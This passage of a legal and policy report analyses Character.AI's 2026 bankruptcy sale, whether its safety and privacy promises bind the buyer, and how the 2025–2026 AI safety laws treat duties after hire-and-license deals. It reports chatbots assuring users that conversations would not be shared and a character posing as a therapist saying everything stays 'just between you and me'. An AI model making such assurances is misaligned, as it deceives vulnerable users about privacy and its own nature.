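The dates do not fit the claim that the deal caused Character.AI's safety failures. The features that Garcia complained of, including characters with human mannerisms, no confirmation of age and no way to exclude indecent content, were already there when her son used the app, and the founders ran the company throughout that time. According to her complaint, the app stores rated it as suitable for children of 12 until August 2024. To show that the deal caused a failure, one would need a safeguard that worked before August 2024 and then stopped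 working, or one that the company had planned and then cancelled. None of the lawsuits or news reports described above identifies either.

The company could also still change its model after the researchers left. It built the version for teenagers about four months later, and says the work took no more than a month. Common Sense Media's findings in April 2025 raise doubts about that model's quality. The original team might have built a better one, though it had not built any version for teenagers in the two years it had the chance.

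The deal prompted Character.AI to switch to outside models, so it would be partly responsible if those models behaved worse with vulnerable users. This narrower claim is harder to dismiss. The switch meant that the company had to rebuild some safeguards and could no longer inspect all the training data. Testing whether the new models behaved worse would require comparing their responses with the old models' responses to the same conversations, with the filters on. Character.AI could have done this, but has published no such comparison. Rising costs might also have forced the switch without any deal, as Perella's explanation suggests.

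Outside pressure explains the improvements better than the change of management does, so it would be equally wrong to credit the deal with them. The company announced measures as the first lawsuit became public, after Futurism's reports, within days of the second lawsuit, and again while facing an FTC inquiry. The appointments of the two heads of safety may be an exception, since they could have come before any of this pressure. Anand says the deal gave the company "insane clarity" about its future as an entertainment business. Having no outside investors may also have made it easier for the company to give up its teenage users, but it waited 15 months after the deal to do so.

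## Character.AI's safety promises in a bankruptcy sale, October to December 2026

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. By 2 December it had chosen a company less than three weeks old to buy its app, brand, AI models and adult users' accounts. The contract the buyer signed in November does not require it to keep any of the safety measures Character.AI had introduced since 2024, including the end of open-ended chat for under-18s. US bankruptcy law gives some protection to promises about users' data but has no comparable rule for promises about how a product behaves. The sale still needs a judge's approval, and the hearing is on 7 and 8 December.

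### The filing and Disney's offer

The company, whose legal name is Character Technologies, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. It cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The high costs are plausible because every reply used computing power and the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

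Character.AI had used Google's $2.7 billion to buy out its investors, and it is unclear how much it kept for running the service. The 2024 deal may also have made the company harder to sell, since Google already had the founders, some of the researchers and a licence to the older models. The company's investment banker instead said that lawsuits and regulatory problems had deterred bidders, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026).

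Disney had already paid Character.AI $7.5 million, and on 13 October the two companies agreed on $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to part of Character.AI's intellectual property. The licence excludes the app, the brand and users' conversations, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Disney therefore did not acquire the things that most of Character.AI's promises to its users cover. If nobody had wanted the rest of the business, the app would have closed and the promises about its behaviour would have lapsed.

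### What a buyer can leave behind under section 363

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets outside the normal course of its business if a judge approves. The company usually agrees terms in advance with one bidder, known as the stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. Disney was the stalking horse for its licence, and a rival had to offer at least $21.7 million to beat it (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). After the auction, the judge hears objections and decides whether to sign a sale order.

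Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer in such a sale chooses the assets and contracts it wants and lists the debts it will take on. All other claims stay with the bankrupt company, and their holders share the proceeds.

Someone who buys a whole business outside bankruptcy runs some risk of successor liability, which is liability for claims against the seller. A section 363 order can remove most of that risk. In a 2003 case about the airline TWA, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges held that a buyer could take the assets free of employees' discrimination claims against the seller. A family whose child came to harm on Character.AI in 2025 would probably have to claim against the old company, which will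 soon have no business, rather than the new owner.

The buyer's protection from earlier claims has limits. In 2016 an appeals court in New York let some car owners pursue the new General Motors over a defect that the old company had known about but not disclosed to them before its bankruptcy sale. Parents who do not yet know what a chatbot told their child might try a similar argument, although that ruling does not bind courts in Delaware. A sale order also does not excuse what a buyer does later, so the new owner will have to answer for any harm the chatbots cause after the sale.

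Character.AI's promise to keep minors out of open-ended chat is neither a debt nor a claim on the company's property. The new owner did not make that promise and so can drop it without a court order.

### The states' conditions for any buyer

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court which problems any sale would have to address. Several of them had been investigating Character.AI since the first lawsuit over a user's death. They had negotiated with the company to resolve these problems but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. An agreement might have made a large difference, because settlements with state regulators often bind a company's successors. Without one, the states had their investigations and Kentucky's lawsuit.

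Bot Mutiny lists the conditions the states wanted a buyer to meet. Five concern how the product behaves or what the company says about it, and four concern data. The right-hand column shows how far Character.AI had already gone toward meeting them.

| Condition | Subject | What Character.AI had done |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks that rely on more than a stated birth date | Product | Introduced checks, which Kentucky says children could get around |
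| Limits on minors' open-ended chats | Product | Ended these chats for under-18s but kept Stories |
| No characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers | Product | Added warnings against relying on characters for professional advice |
| Safeguards for users in crisis | Product | Added pop-ups with details of a helpline |
| No misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human | Product | Put a notice on every chat that the character is not a real person |
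| A privacy programme | Data | Published a privacy policy |
| Advertising opt-outs that work across devices | Data | Said that it did not share chat content for advertising |
| No training on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to | Data | Let users in the UK and EU opt out of training |
| A chance for every user to delete their data before a sale | Data | Made no such offer when it announced the auction result |

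The states thought the company's own measures were inadequate. They objected that the under-18 limit applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors and did not cover Stories. They also warned that the limit "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a purchaser.

*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, by Giella, reports that Character.AI described the limit as one of several "extraordinary steps" that were more conservative in many respects than those of its peers. This description suggests that no regulator had ordered the limit. A new owner could readmit teenagers without permission from Character.AI or its former users, though it would have to comply with any law on companion chatbots.

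The new owner might be tempted to abandon Character.AI's safety promises. By March 2025 people had opened more than 21.6 million US accounts, and the holders of over 2.1 million of them, about a tenth, had given an age under 18. That doesn't count children who lied about their age. But the lawsuits over teenagers are part of the reason the company was so hard to sell, and an owner that has just escaped liability for old chats has a strong motive to avoid new claims.

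### Toysmart and the privacy ombudsman

The Bankruptcy Code's rule on personal data stems from the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop in which Disney held a majority stake. Toysmart's privacy policy promised that it would never share customers' information with a third party. When the shop failed in 2000, it advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued Toysmart for deception and also alleged that it had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

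In a settlement that July, Toysmart agreed to sell the list only together with its whole website. The buyer had to be in a related business and follow Toysmart's privacy policy, so the promise would have passed to the buyer. Many states objected that any sale would break the promise, which had said "never", and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the conditions before a buyer had appeared. Early in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

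In 2005, Congress added a rule to the Bankruptcy Code for companies whose privacy policy, on the day they file for bankruptcy, prohibits the transfer of personal information to unaffiliated parties. Such a company can sell the information only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or with the court's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department's supervisor of bankruptcy cases, appoints an independent person as ombudsman on the court's order. The ombudsman tells the judge what privacy consumers would lose or gain and how to reduce the losses, but cannot block a sale.

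Character.AI told the court on 27 October that it did not need one, because its policy permitted the transfer. anoni.net found an August 2025 version that said the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or a sale of its assets. The U.S. Trustee called the policy ambiguous. Character.AI had updated it on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted to see the earlier versions and learn how the company had told users about the changes.

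In November the states added that the policy had told users "we do not sell" personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes this wording from a press release by California's attorney general. The statement may be consistent with the clause on business transfers, because a company can refuse to trade in its users' data and still reserve the right to transfer the data with the whole business. California's consumer privacy law makes much the same distinction, since its definition of a sale generally excludes transfers to a buyer that takes control of a bankrupt business.

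On the wording of the statute, Character.AI therefore seems to have the better argument. But the rule has a weakness, because only the policy in force when a company files counts. Toysmart got into trouble because its policy said "never", and a company can avoid that by adding a clause on business transfers, even a few months before it files. Someone who confided in a chatbot in 2023 did so under the policy in force at the time. In the WhatsApp case, the FTC's position was that a company must keep its promises about data it has already collected, which would make the earlier versions relevant even if they do not count under the Bankruptcy Code.

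The chatbots themselves also promised users privacy. The U.S. Trustee quoted one that told a user it would not share their conversation "without your explicit permission". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist said that everything would stay "just between you and me". A chatbot's improvised reply is not a privacy policy, so it probably cannot trigger the ombudsman rule, but it could matter more under consumer protection laws against deception.

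At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment of one, and the U.S. Trustee had selected the privacy lawyer Lucy Thomson. The order does not necessarily mean that the judge thought the policy prohibited the sale, since Character.AI had said it was willing to agree to an ombudsman under appropriate circumstances. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), Thomson's brief covers any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive information or "AI-related assets and platform operations". But she advises on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy, and a chatbot can endanger a teenager without revealing anything about them.

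### The blank contract and the signed one

On 5 November Character.AI filed a blank contract for anyone who wanted to buy the assets outside Disney's licence. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 48-page form with gaps for the price, the deposit and the list of assets. The form offered everything "as is" and included none of the states' nine conditions. It also excluded investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a material adverse effect, so a buyer could not treat them as a serious fault in the assets.

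Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day Character.AI named it the stalking horse bidder for the app and the other remaining assets, with an offer to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. The two companies signed their contract on 16 November. Colin Adams, by then Character.AI's chief executive, signed for the seller.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, compared the signed contract with the blank form and found new statements by Character.AI on privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. These statements all expire when the sale closes.

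These statements cover the same subjects as Character.AI's safety promises, but Character.AI makes them to tell the buyer what it is getting. If the buyer found out before closing that one of them was false, it could normally refuse to complete the purchase or ask for better terms. After closing, it has no claim. Many bankruptcy sales work this way because the seller pays the money out to its creditors and has nothing left for a dissatisfied buyer to recover. Even if the statements lasted for years, they would not protect users, because they do not oblige anyone to keep checking ages.

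The buyer, for its part, accepts no privacy or safety rules for the time after closing. The contract also sets out what the judge's order must contain:

- The order must let users' chats and account data move to the buyer without further consent from anyone.
- It must find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing.
- It must not impose obligations on the buyer that the buyer has not accepted.

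The last of these matters most for the under-18 limit. The contract did not mention the states' conditions, so the sale order was the obvious place to put them. Smirks and Pangs made it a term of the deal that the order contain no such conditions, which gave it grounds to withdraw if the judge added any.

By 20 November, when the states objected to the sale, their coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) warned that the buyer would have no obligation to honour users' requests to delete their data. The contract imposes no such obligation, but the warning is probably too broad as a description of the law. Oregon, California and other states give residents a legal right to have their data deleted, and that right would apply to a new owner of sufficient size. Users in states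 without such a law have less protection.

The states also complained that nobody knew who was behind Smirks and Pangs. In late November Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The FTC had wanted Toysmart's buyer to be in a related business, presumably because such a firm would use the customer list much as Toysmart had. Smirks and Pangs is an investment firm's new subsidiary and has no record of running a chatbot or keeping promises about one.

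### The auction and the under-18 accounts

The auction took place on schedule at the start of December, and Smirks and Pangs had to pay much more than it first offered. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the Smirks and Pangs bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder and can buy the platform if that sale falls through. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The two winning bids total about 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

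Character.AI's announcement also says that no under-18 users' accounts, and no data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs, a change the states had been pressing for. This appears to be new, since *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) still reported on 30 November that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The exclusion's protection depends on how the company identifies minors. In their October notice, the states argued that children used Character.AI without adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, and that the company had probably recorded a significant amount of their data as adults' data. If the company sorts accounts by the age users gave at sign-up, the buyer will get the chats of every child who claimed to be 18. The later age checks may have identified some of these children but cannot have identified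 those who had already stopped using the app.

A similar problem affects users who gave their real age. Someone who joined at 16 in early 2023 is now an adult. Character.AI refers to "accounts of under-18 users" but doesn't say whether that means people who are under 18 today or people who were under 18 when they wrote the messages. If it means only people who are under 18 today, three years of a teenager's conversations could transfer because the user has since turned 18. The judge could settle this with one sentence in the sale order.

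The exclusion also does not mention the models, which are part of the sale. Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains them on people's interactions. In their November objection, the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. Jones supports this, arguing that deleting the chats would not prove that a model had retained nothing from them. Researchers can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. Even when they cannot, the company keeps whatever commercial benefit the chats brought.

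The FTC has made companies destroy models as well as data before. It did so in 2022 with the weight-loss company WW, over an app that collected information from children under 13, and also with the photo app Everalbum. Both orders came from settlements, after the FTC had investigated the data involved. No court has yet found that Character.AI trained on children's chats unlawfully, and a bankruptcy judge with a few weeks to approve a sale is badly placed to decide whether it did. The quickest way to find out would be to examine the company's records, which the ombudsman could ask to see before the sale closes. According to the states, Character.AI told its buyer that it had kept track of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

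### Why promises about data travel better than promises about the product

The states lost some early arguments in this case, but they obtained an ombudsman, the name of the buyer's backer and an exclusion for minors' accounts. They have not obtained a binding limit on what the chatbots may do. One reason for the difference is that a promise about data is attached to something the company sells. People handed over their records on certain terms, and a court can examine whether the buyer will respect them.

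A promise about a product's behaviour mostly concerns the future. Character.AI could have ended its under-18 limit at any time by announcing the change. A consumer regulator would have had a case against the company if it had let teenagers back in while its original announcement of the limit was still online, but a much weaker one if it had reversed the limit openly. The new owner will be in the same position from its first day. Removing minors' existing accounts protects what they wrote in the past, but it doesn't protect a 15-year-old who opens an account in 2027.

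The two kinds of promise can conflict. Better age checks usually require a company to collect more information about its users, perhaps a photograph or an identity document. Watching for signs of suicidal thoughts means analysing private conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) notes that the data for sale includes risk scores that Character.AI assigned to some accounts. An owner that deleted all of this would have less sensitive data to lose, but would know less about which users were in danger.

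When Character.AI announced the result, it described Smirks and Pangs as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made no comparable statement when they hired the staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, so this is the closest that any buyer or hiring company in these cases has come to taking over a start-up's promises. But the statement comes from the seller and names no measures, and the contract of 16 November contains nothing that goes as far. The announcement does not reproduce the amended terms, which might contain more. If the new owner repeated the commitment in its own name and listed the measures, starting with the under-18 limit, state regulators could compare its conduct with what it had promised.

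### What the judge can still change

Judge Shannon can approve the sale as it stands, add conditions or refuse it. Character.AI moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and it expects to complete both transactions around the end of the month.

His position is stronger than it was in November. Smirks and Pangs was then the only known bidder for the app, and a demanding order could have driven it away and forced the service to close, leaving the creditors only Disney's money. Now a backup bidder exists, and the price has more than tripled. Smirks and Pangs might accept an order to keep the under-18 limit, particularly if it means what Character.AI has said on its behalf. If it refused, the states would at least learn something about its plans. New conditions could still lower the price, and the creditors would bear the loss.

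The judge's earlier decisions do not make clear what he will do. He rejected the states' objections to the auction rules, but he also ordered the ombudsman's appointment and insisted on knowing who was behind the bid. A condition on minors' data would go only modestly beyond those orders. A condition on how the chatbots treat minors would be a larger step, because a bankruptcy court's main task in approving a sale is to see that the creditors get a fair price through a fair process.

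If the sale goes through, Character Technologies will be left with the cash, the claims against it and, apparently, the data of the minors whose accounts do not transfer, but it will no longer have the app those accounts were for. The company has announced that Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts, but has not said whether it will delete them.

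## Whether the safety laws of 2025 and 2026 make duties follow the staff or the models

Most of the safety promises in these cases were voluntary. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers whose models are on the European market. None of the four laws transfers a developer's duties to another company when its employees move there. The American laws place the duties on the company that trained the model, and the EU law places them on the company that put it on the market. After a hire-and-license deal, the start-up is usually the company that did both.

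In an invented test case, a start-up earned $550 million in 2026. It has trained a chatbot model using more computing power than the highest threshold in any of these laws. Under its published framework, a team of ten tests every new model for dangerous capabilities and can stop a release. In June 2027 a larger firm hires 190 of the start-up's 200 employees, including all ten testers, and pays $600 million for a non-exclusive licence to the model.

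| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
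| Revenue needed for the framework duty | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The American laws would probably not have covered Inflection at the time of its deal. The company said that training Inflection-2, its November 2023 model, took about 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold and about equal to the European one.

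### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Because this definition covers past training, a start-up that trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer after the staff who trained it leave.

The larger firm does not become a frontier developer by licensing the start-up's model. It would have to use the threshold amount of computing power itself, and light fine-tuning of the model would probably not be enough. The text is a little unclear because the threshold for a model counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, while the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used".

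A firm rich enough to make such a deal may well have trained its own frontier models. If so, SB 53 already covers it, and it must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. The Act does not say the firm must have trained that model itself, so it could have to publish a report if it launched the start-up's newest model on its cloud service. But the firm's framework only has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and a licensed model may not be one of them.

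Only a large frontier developer has to write and follow a framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The start-up was large on the day of the deal because of its 2026 sales. SB 53 does not define gross revenues, but a licence fee would normally count, so the $600 million received in 2027 would keep the start-up large throughout 2028, when it may have only ten employees. Microsoft's reported fee of $620 million to Inflection would have exceeded the threshold on its own. The start-up would probably stop being large in 2029, when only its 2028 sales would count.

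An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. A hiring company that buys no shares would not normally qualify. However, Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* reads affiliates as "potentially including major investors", which could matter where the hiring company also holds a stake or lends money, as Microsoft did with Inflection. If the larger firm did control the start-up, the start-up would still count as large while that control lasted, because the larger firm's revenues would be included. The larger firm would not become responsible for the start-up's framework, because affiliates matter only for the revenue test.

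While the start-up is large, it must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and SB 53 has no exception for a company that loses its staff. If it launched a model that no testing team had reviewed, it would break both its framework and the law. The ten remaining employees can hire new testers, launch nothing, or rewrite the framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must describe, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but lets the company decide what to say about them. The start-up could replace the testing team's power to stop a release with a review by management, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

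Even that would be an improvement on what happened at Inflection, which never publicly explained what had become of its 2023 policy. But the penalty is a weak deterrent, because one violation would cost the start-up at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of its licence fee.

Once the start-up stops being a large developer, it no longer has a legal duty to follow its framework. It would still have to publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up could break these rules without risking a fine under the Act.

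Licensing an unreleased model might itself trigger a duty. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, as a licence does. The start-up would then seem to owe a transparency report on the day of the deal. However, the Act exempts sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate it, and the larger firm could say it wanted the model for further development.

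California may revise these definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of companies to cover among the state's early design decisions. Legislators could amend the definitions so that a developer remains classed as large for as long as the public can use its frontier model, even if its revenue falls.

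### Whistleblowers who change employer

SB 53's whistleblower rules best protect people who stay in one job. They cover an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not prevent such an employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not punish the employee for doing so. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects.

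Suppose one of the ten testers, now at the larger firm, learns that the start-up has launched a model without testing it. The ban on retaliation covers reports about a developer's own activities, so it would not clearly stop the new employer from punishing the tester for reporting the old one. The start-up can no longer dismiss the tester, but it might threaten to enforce a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports, and a court could reasonably apply this to an agreement the tester signed while working at the start-up. But the definition of a covered employee is written in the present tense and does not mention former employees.

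A tester who moves into product development would also stop being a covered employee at the larger firm. California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to employees in any role, and SB 53 leaves it intact. Section 1102.5 mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it would be less useful for reporting a danger that broke no law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. In the test case, the start-up would have to keep the channel running even if everyone entitled to use it had left.

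### New York's missing transfer clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nearly included a rule for moving duties from one company to another. Under a June 2025 State Senate draft, if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient would have become the large developer and taken on the duties.

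Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a copy of an alert by the law firm Wiley, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the original article with one modelled on California's law. The new article has no clause on transferring intellectual property rights.

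The clause would not have changed the result of the test case. The start-up still owns the model and can license it to others, so it has not transferred full rights and would have remained responsible. In other deals, a start-up could have avoided the clause by retaining a single right, such as permission to keep using the model.

The missing clause matters more for outright sales. Buying a frontier model that it did not train does not make a company a frontier developer in California or New York. The seller trained the model but no longer has it and may soon close. A sale like Character.AI's, but of a more powerful model, could leave nobody with a legal duty to follow a safety framework for that model, unless the buyer is already a large frontier developer.

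The final text also omits the draft's test for a large developer, which depended mainly on having spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A start-up cannot undo that spending, so it would have kept its duties even if its revenue collapsed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the computing-power test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level.

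Another part of the June draft would have made affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. A claimant might have used this against a hire-and-license deal, although a hiring company with no stake in the start-up could have denied being affiliated with it. The final Act contains nothing similar.

New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. A non-exclusive licence does not change the owner. The statement covers the company's addresses, main owners and three contact people, but not its safety staff. In the test case, the start-up might have to renew the statement because its contacts had left, but the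 new statement would not show that the testers had gone. The office can add reporting requirements, so it could require developers to report on safety staff without a new law.

### Illinois's audits and the threat of federal preemption

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety procedures. A competent auditor examining the start-up in 2028 should discover that the testing team has gone, and the start-up would have to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. This law would be the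 most likely of the three to expose the problem, but only while the start-up still counts as large.

Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model, whereas the other two states write "has trained". A start-up that has stopped training models might argue that the Illinois law no longer covers it. The argument is fairly weak, because some duties, such as reporting incidents, apply to models already in use.

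Federal law may displace all three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override the states' laws. Depending on its wording, a duty of care could bind whichever company offers a model to the public, including a licensee.

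### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The EU's stricter requirements start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Above that level, a provider must evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

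If the start-up's model was already on the EU market, the start-up is still its provider after the deal, and losing staff or revenue does not end its duties. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years. The authorities could therefore contact the representative and read the documentation even if everyone who wrote it had left.

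The larger firm will be the provider of any new models that its recruits build and that it puts on the EU market. It can also become the provider of a modified version of the licensed model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The firm's duties then cover only the modification.

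Responsibility is less clear if the larger firm offers the unmodified model under a new name. Under the AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties when it puts its name on someone else's high-risk AI system, but the Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. The start-up would probably remain the model's provider, with the larger firm responsible for any product it built around the model.

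The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signature does not pass to a firm that hires the signatory's staff, so researchers could move from a start-up that had signed to a larger firm that had not, much as 01.AI's researchers did under the Seoul commitments.

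The code deals with a mass departure better than the American laws do. Its safety chapter requires signatories to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks adequate resources, including staff. Signatories must also reassess their framework if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their ability to follow it. The loss of all ten testers would surely qualify. If the start-up withdrew from the code, it would still have to comply with the AI Act and show the Commission how. Inflection had no such legal duty when it failed to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments.

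### When an abandoned promise becomes deception

The framework rules in the American laws don't cover many start-ups because they are too small. The main legal way to enforce these start-ups' voluntary promises in the United States is still the FTC's power over deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In a second version of the test case, the start-up's model is just below the American thresholds, so its framework is voluntary.

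As with Character.AI's under-18 limit, the FTC would have a much better case if the start-up released an untested model while the framework was still online than if it openly withdrew the framework first. The agency presumes that express claims like the framework's matter to consumers. Customers who signed up before an open withdrawal may have relied on the promise, but a promise about the future does not become deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would need more, such as evidence that the start-up never intended to keep the promise.

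The start-up might also delete the framework without telling anyone. The FTC could then argue that the start-up misled existing customers by omission, because they would reasonably assume that the tests continued. This would be harder to prove, particularly if few customers had read the framework.

SB 53 is stricter on this point for large frontier developers. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, and the attorney general does not have to show that any consumer was likely to rely on those statements. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

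In a 2014 letter on WhatsApp's privacy promises, Jessica Rich, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said Facebook and WhatsApp would need users' affirmative consent before using data WhatsApp already held in ways that broke the promises. For data collected later, she recommended that the companies let users opt out of any change, or at least make clear that users could stop using the service.

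A promise to test future models is more like a promise about future data. Even if the FTC treated it the same way, the start-up could probably drop the promise by telling its users and giving them a chance to leave.

The letter also applies poorly to the hiring company, because Facebook was about to own WhatsApp and control how it handled user data. In the test case, the larger firm would be liable only for its own statements, such as advertising the licensed model as the product of a testing programme that it knew had ended.

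Rich's letter gave the views of FTC staff and was not a court ruling. In August 2016 WhatsApp said it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of some uses of the data. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that this was not the affirmative consent the letter had called for. The agency did not bring a public case over the change, so the letter's reasoning was not tested.

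Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers cannot sue under it. Many state consumer laws allow individuals to sue, but California's Unfair Competition Law requires them to have lost money or property, which users of a free chatbot would find difficult to show.

The FTC's remedies are limited too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way to get refunds directly through the courts. For a first deception offence, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. These orders commonly last 20 years and bind the company's successors, so they offer more protection than the original promise. But a firm that only hired the start-up's staff and licensed its model would probably not count as a successor.
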